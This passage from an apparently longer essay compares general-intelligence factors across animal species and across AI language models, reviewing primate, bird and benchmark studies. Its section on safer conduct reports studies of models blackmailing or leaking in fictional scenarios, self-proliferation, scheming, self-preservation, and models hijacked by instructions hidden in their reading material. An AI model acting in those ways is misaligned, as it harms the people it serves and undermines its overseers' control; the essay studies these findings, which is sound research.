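Counting significant results is a crude method, and researchers may have left null results unpublished. Still, the pattern is evidence against Scott Alexander's use of the encephalisation quotient to space species on his "Zoological IQ" scale, at least among primates. Moravec used the better measure, scaling up from the retina by weight alone.

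### Factors within one species

A general factor among individuals of the same species would make a factor between species more believable, although the two are separate findings. Amici and colleagues report that studies of mice found a general factor explaining 23 to 44 per cent of the variance, compared with about 40 per cent in humans. They add that the experimenters described the mouse tasks as diverse, but that the tasks were basically all spatial. A mouse with a good sense of direction would therefore do well on all of them.

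Banerjee and colleagues tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, on a broader set of 11 tasks, including reaching round a clear barrier, telling quantities apart, tracking an object and getting food out of a puzzle. Every task correlated positively with a general factor, but the correlations ran only from 0.25 to 0.54. On average, the factor explained about 13 per cent of the variance in a task (the mean of the squared correlations). It predicted which of two monkeys would do better 64.5 per cent of the time. Because this test used the same results from which they had estimated the factor, they repeated the procedure on 10,000 sets of random numbers. Only 2.4 per cent of the random sets did as well.

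A study that tested chimpanzees on 15 tasks, which Amici and colleagues also review, found no single factor that explained performance across the tasks. One factor covered the spatial tasks, a second covered two physical and two social tasks, and the remaining tasks fitted neither. Honey bees that did well on one task tended to do well on others, but song sparrows showed no such pattern. Oddly, a sign of general intelligence appears in tamarins and bees but not in chimpanzees, and the choice of tests may be the reason.

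An experiment with pheasants shows how much the choice of tests can matter. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) raised 31 chicks under identical conditions and gave each bird nine tasks. They found no significant general factor across all nine. They then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 sets produced a significant general factor, which explained 28 to 35 per cent of the variance. A researcher who had used only one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants, with a figure inside the range for mice. Van Horik and colleagues list dogs among the species in which others have reported a general factor, and their result is a reason to check which tests any such report used.

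Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed this literature and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They added that researchers still need to show, especially in primates, that the general factor measures what people mean by intelligence. This reading is fair because positive correlations are common but often weak, and a factor can come from tests that resemble one another.

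### Primates out of order

Amici and colleagues tried to avoid such problems by giving seven primate species comparable tests and keeping each animal's own results. The 99 animals were chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks fell into four domains:

- **Inhibition:** holding back a tempting but useless action, such as grabbing at food through a clear panel.
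- **Memory:** finding food under one of three cups after 30 seconds or 30 minutes.
- **Transposition:** keeping track of hidden food while the experimenter swaps the cups around.
- **Support:** pulling the cloth or string that actually has the food on it.

Differences in overall level between species, which represent the general factor here, explained 17 per cent of the variance. Another 17 per cent came from species doing better or worse in a particular domain than their overall level would predict. The remaining 66 per cent was error, which is unsurprising given that some tasks had one or two trials. The great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall. Spider monkeys beat all the apes on support tasks, and orangutans were unexpectedly good at inhibition.

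Leaving out the error, the two equal shares imply that a species' true levels in any two domains correlate at 17/(17 + 17), or 0.5. By the formula above, two random species would change places between domains a third of the time. On Deaner's figures, two tasks that each correlate with the ranking at 0.89 correlate with each other at about 0.79, and two genera would change places about a fifth of the time. The margins of error are wide, and Deaner's figure still includes experimental noise that this calculation removes from Amici's. People cite the two studies on opposite sides, but both imply that the ladder sometimes fails, and they differ on how often.

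Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of animals. Amici's seven species all rank near the top of Deaner's list, and a common factor usually shrinks when the range of ability is narrow. Amici and colleagues doubt this explanation, because one might also expect similar species to have similar patterns of skill, but they don't rule it out. They favour the difference in tasks as an explanation, because Deaner's set had almost nothing on inhibition and included tool use, at which apes excel. A weakness of their own study is that four of the six experimenters collected data in only one domain, so a species might look good at memory because of who tested it. When they reanalysed only the three monkey species, which one person had tested, the domain-specific share was 13 per cent, not much lower than for all seven.

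A wider range of primates has taken the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks first used to compare chimpanzees and orangutans with two-year-old children. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave it to three species of lemur and compared their results with those of chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and macaques from earlier studies. A chimpanzee's brain is about 368 cubic centimetres and a mouse lemur's is 1.6, so if absolute brain size mattered for every task, their scores should have differed clearly throughout.

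A ladder appeared only on tasks about space, such as following hidden food as it moves, where the apes and baboons mostly beat the lemurs. On tasks about quantity, the only significant difference was that chimpanzees beat ring-tailed lemurs. Chimpanzees also led on understanding causes, but mainly because of a task that required raking in food with a stick, which is hard for an animal with a weak grip. Without that task, they beat only mouse lemurs.

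The order reversed on the scale labelled "theory of mind", meaning the understanding of what others see and want. Chimpanzees scored significantly below macaques and ring-tailed lemurs. Orangutans scored below those two and also below baboons and ruffed lemurs.

The battery is weak evidence about theory of mind, so the lemurs' results don't show that they understand minds better than apes do. The lemurs failed the part of the scale that tested whether they followed a person's gaze, but did well on the other part, in which a person repeatedly reached towards the cup that held the food. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that monkeys and lemurs may have picked the cup nearest the moving hand, although this doesn't explain why the apes did not do the same. They also cite a study of seven primate species playing a simple game against a human, in which the species with larger brains did better at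 the kind of learning that theory of mind involves. The battery is stronger evidence that a test's label is a poor guide to what an animal needs to pass it, which makes both factors and reversals harder to interpret.

### The cylinder task

All the factors between species described so far come from studies of primates, but the animal ladder runs from insects to humans. Researchers have tried very few tests on such different animals. The best known is the cylinder task, which is supposed to measure the ability to hold back an unhelpful movement.

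The experimenter puts food in the middle of an opaque tube open at both ends, and the animal learns to fetch it from the side. Once the animal does this reliably, the experimenter replaces the tube with a transparent one, so the animal can see the food straight ahead. It passes a trial if it goes round to an opening without first touching the front of the tube. Each animal usually gets ten trials.

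In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published results for 567 animals of 36 species on this task and another called A-not-B, in which an animal repeatedly finds food under cup A, then watches the experimenter move it to cup B and has to resist going back to A. Great apes had the highest scores, and absolute brain size was the best predictor of success. But 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds, so the results were weaker evidence than they seemed for a ladder that reached well beyond primates.

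Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues therefore tested 25 birds of the crow family on the cylinder task in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016). The table compares their results with some of MacLean's.

| Species | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | Correct trials (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100 |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100 |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1 |
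| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97 |
| Bonobo | 341.3 | 95 |
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92 |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80 |
| Domestic dog | 87.0 | 79.1 |

Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times larger. Among birds, species with larger brains scored higher, so brain size may predict success within a group of related animals but not between groups. This may be because brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons, and birds' neurons are densely packed. Ravens and chimpanzees both got everything right, but this doesn't prove they have equal self-control, since one might do better on a harder test.

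Cats matched great apes and corvids when the cylinder was large. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, tested eight pet cats. The cats succeeded on 98.75 per cent of trials with a large glass cylinder, ahead of bonobos, gorillas and jackdaws, but on only 73.75 per cent with a small plastic one, behind dogs and macaques. Tiredness or boredom does not explain the lower score, because the cats were tested with a large plastic cylinder last and scored 97.5 per cent.

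Two further experiments traced the difference to the layout of the apparatus. The cats went round a clear barrier correctly only about half the time when the food touched its far side, but nearly always when the food was 4.5 centimetres behind it. A wider opening also helped, perhaps because a cat could put its head in instead of fishing for the food with a paw. Cats stalk prey that they can see, so it would be strange if they couldn't restrain themselves. A small change in the position of the food moved them a long way up or down the ranking, even though their abilities hadn't changed.

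Parrots, by contrast, did worse than expected. Their brains are as large as those of crows, or larger, with neurons packed about as densely, and they do well when they have to wait for a better reward. Yet in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues, 2017), 38 parrots of four species averaged only 45 per cent on the cylinder task. Several of the results suggest that the task is a poor measure of motor self-regulation.

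Great green macaws were making almost no mistakes by the sixth trial. A single score over ten trials therefore mixes self-control with speed of learning, and perhaps with how readily an animal applies what it learned on the opaque tube to the clear one. In addition, many of the birds' errors were touches on a part of the tube away from the food, which look more like curiosity than failed attempts to grab it. When the researchers counted only touches directed at the food, the macaws' score rose from 59 to 77 per cent. The African grey parrots' score rose only from 34 to 35 per cent, but they were all just a year old and may not have finished developing. Two blue-throated macaws got every trial right, although their species averaged 51 per cent.

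In *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalysed several earlier datasets on what researchers have been calling self-control, including Amici's five inhibition tasks. Those five split into two groups, one containing the A-not-B task and waiting for a larger reward, and the other containing three tasks about getting round obstacles. Across studies, hardly any pair of tasks correlated significantly, and some correlated negatively. In MacLean's full set of mammals and birds, the major groups of animals did not differ significantly on the cylinder task, which Dunbar and Shultz regard as a test of understanding physical causes. Only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the A-not-B task.

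Dunbar and Shultz conclude that only monkeys and apes have "strategic" self-control, the ability to give up something now for something better later, and that it depends on a brain region other animals lack. Their first step, separating the tasks, is more convincing than this conclusion. Each of MacLean's animals had only one trial on A-not-B, as Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues complained in 2016, and some groups contained just one or two species. Crows and parrots are also among the best at declining a small reward now for a larger one later, which seems very similar to strategic self-control. Dunbar and Shultz mention that even cuttlefish do well on tests of delayed reward, but they class most such tests as foraging tasks.

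If reaching round a barrier and waiting for a better meal draw on different abilities, an animal's result on the cylinder task is not evidence of whether it has the kind of self-control that planning might require. The same two researchers had argued three years earlier that much of primate cognition is general, but by 2025 they were describing self-control and causal reasoning as abilities that may have evolved separately.

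### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail took the more radical view that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intellect, and that differences in their results come from differences in the tests. He ruled out any difference in intellect, "either qualitative or quantitative". A qualitative difference would be a mental mechanism that one species has and another lacks. A quantitative one would be a mechanism that both have but one uses more efficiently, for example by learning faster. If he was right, fish and chimpanzees would rank equally on an intelligence ladder, as would all the non-human vertebrates usually placed between them.

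He argued mainly that apparent differences may come from what Bitterman had called contextual variables, such as how hungry the animals are, how much they like the reward, and how well their senses and bodies suit the apparatus. The cats and their cylinders are a good example, as are the chimpanzees that seemed not to know what other individuals could see. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) describes how chimpanzees did poorly when they had to beg for food from people, only some of whom could see them. When they had to compete with another chimpanzee for food, which matters to them in the wild, they took account of what their rival could see.

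Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe a case in which a difference between species disappeared when the context was adjusted. A pigeon sees a sample shape, such as a circle, in the middle of a display and has to peck whichever of two outer shapes matches it. With two shapes there are only four possible displays, so the bird can memorise which side to peck for each. To test whether it has learned the idea of "same", experimenters switch to new stimuli, such as colours. Monkeys cope well with the switch, but in early studies pigeons mostly did not.

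Two changes to the training fixed this. The pigeon had to peck the sample 20 times before the other shapes appeared, so that it treated the sample as a separate thing. It also trained with three shapes, which gives 12 displays and discourages memorising them. Pigeons trained this way coped with new stimuli about as well as monkeys did. Like monkeys, they failed when both new stimuli were shapes.

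Results like this make Macphail's hypothesis hard to refute, because whenever one species does worse than another, a defender can suggest that the experimenters missed something. Macphail accepted that there is "no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables". Colombo and Scarf propose a middle position, in which no species lacks a mechanism that the others have, but species differ in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange things before the ability appears. A monkey needed one response to the sample and two shapes, while a pigeon needed twenty pecks and three shapes. This difference matters a lot for independent planning, because an animal that uses an idea only under exactly the right training is much less likely to use it unprompted.

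In 2021, Colombo, Scarf and Tom Zentall edited a collection of papers on Macphail's hypothesis, covering animals including eels, parrots and spiders. Virtually all the contributors agreed with him that there are no qualitative differences, but most thought there are quantitative ones. Quantitative differences are enough for a ladder, provided that they run in the same direction for different abilities.

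### The case against "one cognition"

Bräuer and colleagues think that abilities don't rise together across animal species. They object to what they call the "one cognition" assumption, that mental skills evolve together and that the human set is the standard for measuring other species. In their account, each skill develops in response to particular demands, so an animal can be outstanding at one skill and ordinary at another.

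They illustrate this with three species they have studied. Chimpanzees do well on many physical and social problems, but orangutans have better self-control, possibly because chimpanzees face more competition for food and benefit from grabbing it quickly. Dogs are exceptionally good at communicating with people, but they are unremarkable at physical problems and cooperate poorly with one another. Wolves are better than dogs at using causal clues to find hidden food. New Caledonian crows make tools to a set pattern, but ravens and keas, a kind of parrot, solve most string-pulling problems more fully. The crows can learn to work together for food, but they don't seem to understand why they need a partner.

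Humans don't do best on every task either. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries seeds for the winter, can remember more than 100 hiding places for months. Chimpanzees have waited longer than human adults for extra food. Pigeons have beaten people at the Monty Hall problem, in which a player picks one of three doors, sees an empty one opened, and may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three. With practice, pigeons learned to switch almost every time, while people kept switching only some of the time, perhaps because they were looking for a rule that would always win.

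These examples refute a strict rank order, even one with humans at the top, but not a general factor. Bräuer and colleagues say they chose to emphasise cases in which a species does well on one skill and poorly on another, and a list of such cases can't show how common they are. They also accept that some skills may cluster in other animals, and object only to assuming that the clusters are the same as in humans. Even if Deaner's ranking were right about 85 comparisons out of 100, there would still be plenty of exceptions to list.

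The species in the list have unusual strengths that suit the way they live. Nutcrackers that forget where they buried their seeds go hungry, and dogs have lived with people for about 30,000 years. In cases like these, what an animal has to do to survive predicts its unusual strengths better than how clever its relatives are. Deaner's ranking works best for primates as far apart as a lemur and a chimpanzee, on tasks that neither has any special reason to be good at.

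## Whether abilities rise together across AI models

AI models are much easier to compare than animals. A chimpanzee and a crow need different apparatus and rewards, and few laboratories can test more than a few dozen of either. Hundreds of language models can answer the same questions in the same form. On standard tests, the evidence that abilities rise together is clearer for AI models than for primates, although researchers disagree about what causes the pattern.

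### Models as test-takers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GSM8K arithmetic word problems, MATH competition math problems, HumanEval short programming tasks, and GPQA doctoral-level science questions. Researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then analyze the table as they would people's scores on a set of mental tests, checking whether the columns all correlate positively and extracting a first component.

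Researchers also have to decide how many factors the table supports. Parallel analysis, a strict method, compares the real table with random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the matching factor in nearly all the random tables. Kaiser's rule, a looser method, keeps every factor that explains more variance than a single test would.

Once the best models all score above 90 per cent on a benchmark, their scores hardly distinguish them, and developers move on to harder tests. Capability indices combine old and new benchmarks into one scale. According to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Anson Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale built from 38 benchmarks. Such an index assumes that one number describes a model well enough, and factor analysis can test that assumption.

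### One dominant factor

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on twelve tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained about 66 per cent of the variance. This factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac still preferred to call the models' abilities achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge and skill. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

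Two analyses from 2026 found an even larger factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. The scores came from the company Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, and one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. Zhu used the same company's leaderboard from 6 July 2026, on which 96 entries from 89 distinct models had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance among those entries.

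These shares are higher than the 40 to 60 per cent typical of human test scores. Part of the reason may be that the models differ so much in size and age, like a test group that mixes toddlers with adults.

Zhu's figure is almost identical to the 79 per cent that Deaner's ranking of primates implied. The average correlation between two of the benchmarks is 0.79, so if scores are roughly normally distributed, two randomly chosen models will swap order between two benchmarks about a fifth of the time. The ranking of AI models is therefore about as consistent across tests as the most consistent ranking of primates.

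Zhu mainly wanted to know whether benchmarks of paid work measure something that academic tests miss. Four of the twelve benchmarks were "economic", covering professional tasks, work at a computer's command line and multi-step tool use. Zhu checked whether these four formed a factor of their own once the effect of release date was removed. They did not, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. Zhu also hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81 per cent.

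The tests give different results because they set different standards. With 96 entries, a second factor had to explain as much variance as 1.57 benchmarks to stand out from random data, but it explained only as much as 0.91. To pass the predictive test, the extra factors only had to reduce the error reliably, even if the reduction was small. Similarly, a school's exam results might show no separate factor for languages, yet a teacher would predict a pupil's French mark slightly better by using the German mark as well as the average. The gain also depended on the prediction method. It appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. For forecasting with the ladder, the 77 per cent matters more than the extra four points.

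### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the factor has changed over time. His table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of its cells are empty. All 28 correlations between the eight benchmarks with the best coverage were positive, and they averaged 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA, the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance.

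He then dropped GPQA, which few early models had taken, and analysed four periods separately.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the factor peaked while every laboratory was taking the same approach, training larger models on more data, so models differed mainly in how far they had taken it. Laboratories then began to specialise. Some tuned models for programming, and some built reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through many steps before answering. He suggests that models then began to differ along a second dimension, between searching deeply for an answer and recalling a wide range of facts.

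The 64 per cent is very weak evidence for this. Four models can differ from one another in at most three independent directions, so even random scores would produce a large first component, averaging roughly 60 per cent for four models on four tests. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not run parallel analysis on this group, and that none of the groups he could test had a significant second factor.

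The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, is better supported but still compares only eight models with seven. Krakauer attributes it to real differences in design, arguing that each period was too short for general progress to matter much. However, average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59 to 80 per cent between these periods. Scores near the top of a test vary less, which may have weakened the factor, as with Amici's primates.

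Krakauer also reports that abilities trade off against one another once the general factor is removed, but the arithmetic almost guarantees this result. Of the ten correlations that remained among the five benchmarks, seven were negative, and the average was −0.24. The first component is nearly a plain average of the five scores, and the remainders after subtracting an average must sum to zero, so if one is high, the others must on balance be low. For five tests with equal weights and equal remaining variance, the average correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

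Although some pairs were negatively correlated, competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with doctoral science (0.59), and arithmetic word problems with programming (0.53). Models may therefore have somewhat different strengths apart from the general factor, though the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods.

### How a factor can appear without a common ability

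AI models have improved so quickly that release date could explain much of their general factor. Similarly, the quality of brakes and radios correlates across cars because cars built in 2020 have better versions of both than cars built in 1960, even though a better radio doesn't improve the brakes. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each of the five benchmarks.

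When he removed the time trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. They averaged 0.71, a level at which two models would swap ranks between benchmarks about a quarter of the time. Zhu's adjustment for date lowered the leading factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the margin of error was wide enough that the share may not have fallen. So a common factor probably exists among models of the same age, but it is probably weaker than it appears before adjusting for date. Zhu adds that this adjustment also removes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods.

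Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found an average correlation of 0.64 between models' scores on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. The correlation fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters.

Two other causes are harder to remove. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so nearly all of them will find a subject easy if the internet covers it well. Developers also try to raise their scores on all the benchmarks that customers and rivals watch. A laboratory with more money can collect both better mathematics problems and better programming examples. Its mathematics and programming scores would then rise together even if neither skill helped the other, and they could diverge once a developer spent on only one.

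The common factor could also reflect a shared ability, such as better use of context or better reasoning. Correlations between finished models can't distinguish this explanation from the others. To do that, researchers could train otherwise identical models on different amounts of one subject and test them on the other subjects.

### Analyses that find several factors

The number of factors researchers find depends a good deal on the method. Ryan Burnell and colleagues tested 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which were reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Aviya Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's looser rule and found eight among 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu lists both results and gives this sensitivity to method as a reason to test prediction as well as structure.

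In Kearns's thesis, a standard model with five factors, the number suggested by parallel analysis, had one dominant factor that held 72 per cent of the variance the puzzles shared. Kearns argued that this factor was largely a stand-in for model size. His own model, which includes size explicitly and assumes an S-shaped rather than a straight-line relation between ability and score, had two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced nearly the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, so the choice of curve, more than the control for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

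Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) ran the largest analysis, *AI Cartography*, which covered more than 4,000 openly available models and six benchmarks. They preferred a structure that gives each model a general ability plus a separate strength or weakness on each benchmark. General ability rose steadily with model size. The separate strength in following instructions did not, and depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model. Tuning that improved it was associated with worse results on "soft reasoning", which requires drawing conclusions from a story.

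Hardy and colleagues also compared the public leaderboard with a ranking by general ability alone. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent was also in the top 1 per cent for general ability. About 90 per cent of that group stayed in the top 10 per cent. Similarly, the animal scale separated species well when they were far apart on it but badly when they were close together.

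Benchmarks also may not measure what their names suggest. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of them and found that only 53 per cent came with any evidence that they did. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, than on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They propose measuring how widely and reliably a model performs, without assuming that a hidden quantity called intelligence explains its performance. They also warn against plain averages, because a system that fails only the hardest tasks can have the same average as one that fails trivial ones.

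### Strange intelligence

Philosophers have made a similar argument against the ladder itself. Susan Schneider, for example, objects to the common picture in which AI climbs from narrow skill to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. She describes today's chatbots as "savant" systems, far above people at some things and far below them at others. She warns that people who wait for an AI that resembles a normal human before preparing for anything more powerful may be caught off guard.

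Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take the objection further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and argue that there are too many possible goals and environments to combine into one score without arbitrary choices. The same system could score high under one reasonable set of weights and low under another. They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to remain "strange", combining superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make. It follows that neither a ridiculous mistake nor a high IQ score shows how strong a system is in general.

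Haznitrama and colleagues found some of this strangeness in ten models from 2025. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. On the hard picture version, people scored 0.88 out of 1 without a record of their moves and almost perfectly with one, so their difficulty was remembering. Several models scored close to zero even with the full record, because they had trouble using information they had been given. Adding a written description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. Only eleven people took the test, and newer models may have closed the gap, but an average over text benchmarks would not reveal a gap of this kind.

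The main reply is that a strong factor still forecasts well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly, and on standard benchmarks they correlate strongly. These strong correlations also make the choice of weights less important. Suppose two people split Zhu's twelve benchmarks into two sets of six, and each ranks the models by their average on one set. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.79, the two averages correlate at (6 × 0.79) ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.79), or about 0.96, so the two rankings would be almost the same.

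The reply works only for tests like these. Zhu left the one benchmark that used pictures out of the main analysis because too few models had taken it. In the data from Haznitrama and colleagues, scores on picture puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. A weakness shared by every model also wouldn't affect the general factor, just as an ability shared by all people doesn't affect the general factor in humans. AI models could therefore form an orderly ladder of their own and still have no sensible place on the animal one. A model's rank among other models is good evidence of how well it can program, but it can't show whether the model has reached the level of a cat.

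People often interpret the evidence through a view of intelligence they already hold. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who think intelligence is one universal capacity, from pluralists, who think it is many capacities tied to particular settings. When larger models improve on many benchmarks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see a series of separate improvements. Realists therefore worry most about superintelligence, and pluralists about different dangers in different uses. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and people assessing risk would do better to measure dangerous properties directly.

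### Whether safer conduct rises with capability

The benchmarks behind these factors measure abilities and hardly test what goals a model pursues or whether it obeys. The closest is instruction-following, which tests whether a model can keep to requirements such as a word limit, not whether it will obey when it has a reason not to. Even a perfect general factor across these benchmarks would therefore support only the part of the ladder that concerns ability.

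Some safety benchmarks meant to measure conduct also measure ability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) cites work by Richard Ren and colleagues on "safetywashing", in which ordinary gains in capability pass for gains in safety. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rise strongly with general capability. On MASK, a later benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge, honesty showed no correlation with capability.

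*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) directly compares models released in 2024 and 2025, using MMLU and GPQA to measure general knowledge. The correlations below use both benchmarks, except the one with R-Judge, which uses only MMLU. In R-Judge, a model must decide whether a record of another agent's actions is unsafe.

| What the test measures | Models | Correlation with knowledge |
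|---|---|---|
| Recognising unsafe actions (R-Judge) | 20 | +0.71 |
| Completing retail customer-service tasks | 20 | +0.60 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | 21 | −0.44 |
| The same scenarios, with further models | 19 | +0.07 |

Models that know more are better at recognising unsafe behaviour, but they are not reliably better at avoiding it. The correlation of −0.44 disappeared in the further models, and the pooled correlation was only −0.16, so this is weak evidence that they are worse. Wang and colleagues saw a similar change in the correlation between two of their safety benchmarks, which was −0.64 across seven models and +0.02 across eighteen. A quarter of random sets of seven from those eighteen had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is also a reason for caution about Krakauer's small groups.

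A low score for harm can also come from incompetence. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, and its score does not distinguish refusing from failing. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on this test. It is a small model with nearly the lowest score for science knowledge, and it was among the easiest to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was reading. Its good result on AgentHarm may therefore reflect inability more than good conduct.

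*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves). Safety on this benchmark had a correlation of only about 0.10 with LMArena ratings of models' general quality, so those ratings accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the differences in safety.

Conduct may nevertheless have a general factor of its own. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation by users, acceptance of correction, and scheming. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. The exception was self-preservation. Models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on general alignment, meaning good behaviour across the whole set.

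This factor could also be an artifact of the grading. A single AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded every conversation, and a judge with a good overall impression may score generously on everything. Its scores correlated well with human ratings (0.84), but it and the human raters seldom picked out the same faults. Models from the same developer also tended to rank close together. Anthropic's three models came first, second and fourth of the 24, and Mistral's three came last, with its large model below its small one. Companies that work hard on one kind of good behaviour probably work hard on the others too.

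If so, conduct depends more on what developers train for than on how capable a model is. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, similarly describes gains in capability and safety as only partially correlated. It reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvement would predict. A weak correlation among today's models therefore reflects developers' current choices. It could become positive if the leading companies put more of their effort into safety, or negative if they trained their most capable models to finish tasks regardless of the consequences.

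## Planning in animals

Many animals prepare for the future without planning. A squirrel born in spring buries nuts in autumn, even though it has never experienced winter. Natural selection has favoured squirrels that bury nuts, so a squirrel can do this without expecting the cold.

Learned behaviour can also resemble planning. An animal tends to repeat what it did before a reward, and it can build up long sequences this way. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) gives the example of a rabbit that has often heard a click just before getting food. The click becomes rewarding in itself, and the rabbit will learn new behaviour that earns only a click. A trainer can then add an earlier step, and another before that. Each step only has to lead to something the rabbit has come to like, so the finished routine can look planned even if the rabbit didn't have the food in mind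 from the start.

The rabbit's learning is model-free, like that of Moravec's mouselike robot, and relies on a stored value for each action. Planning, by contrast, is model-based prediction, in which an animal stores what leads to what and works out an action's value when it has to choose.

It is hard to tell whether an animal is predicting the outcome of an action or relying on a stored value for it until something changes. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sweet pellets. The experimenter feeds it the pellets away from the lever and then makes it ill, so that it no longer wants them. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets. If it predicts the outcome of pressing, it presses less straight away, but if it has only a stored value for pressing, it carries on, because nothing bad has ever followed a press. Real rats often press less, at least before long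 training has made pressing a habit. Lind recommends testing without rewards like this because the animals can't learn the right answer during the test.

### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis and the spoon test

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, animals can plan only for needs they feel at the time. On this view, a hungry chimpanzee may work out how to reach a banana, but only a human will pack a lunch right after breakfast. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, traces the idea to work by Doris Bischof-Köhler in 1985. Bennett placed the ability to plan for a need not yet felt in early primates, but if the hypothesis is right, only humans have it.

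The usual test of animal foresight, the spoon test, is named after an Estonian folktale, which Science News' *Mental Leap* retells. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. In the test, an animal learns about a problem that it needs a tool to solve. Later, when it can't work on the problem, it chooses from several objects. It gets a chance to use what it chose only after a delay.

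Passing a spoon test does not refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. An ape that likes grapes probably wants them when it picks the tool as well as when it uses it, so it is preparing for a future opportunity rather than a future need. Zentall counts spoon tests with apes and ravens as evidence against the hypothesis, alongside experiments on food-storing jays. The jay experiments are more relevant, because some of them separated what the birds wanted at the time from what they would want later.

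### Scrub-jays storing breakfast

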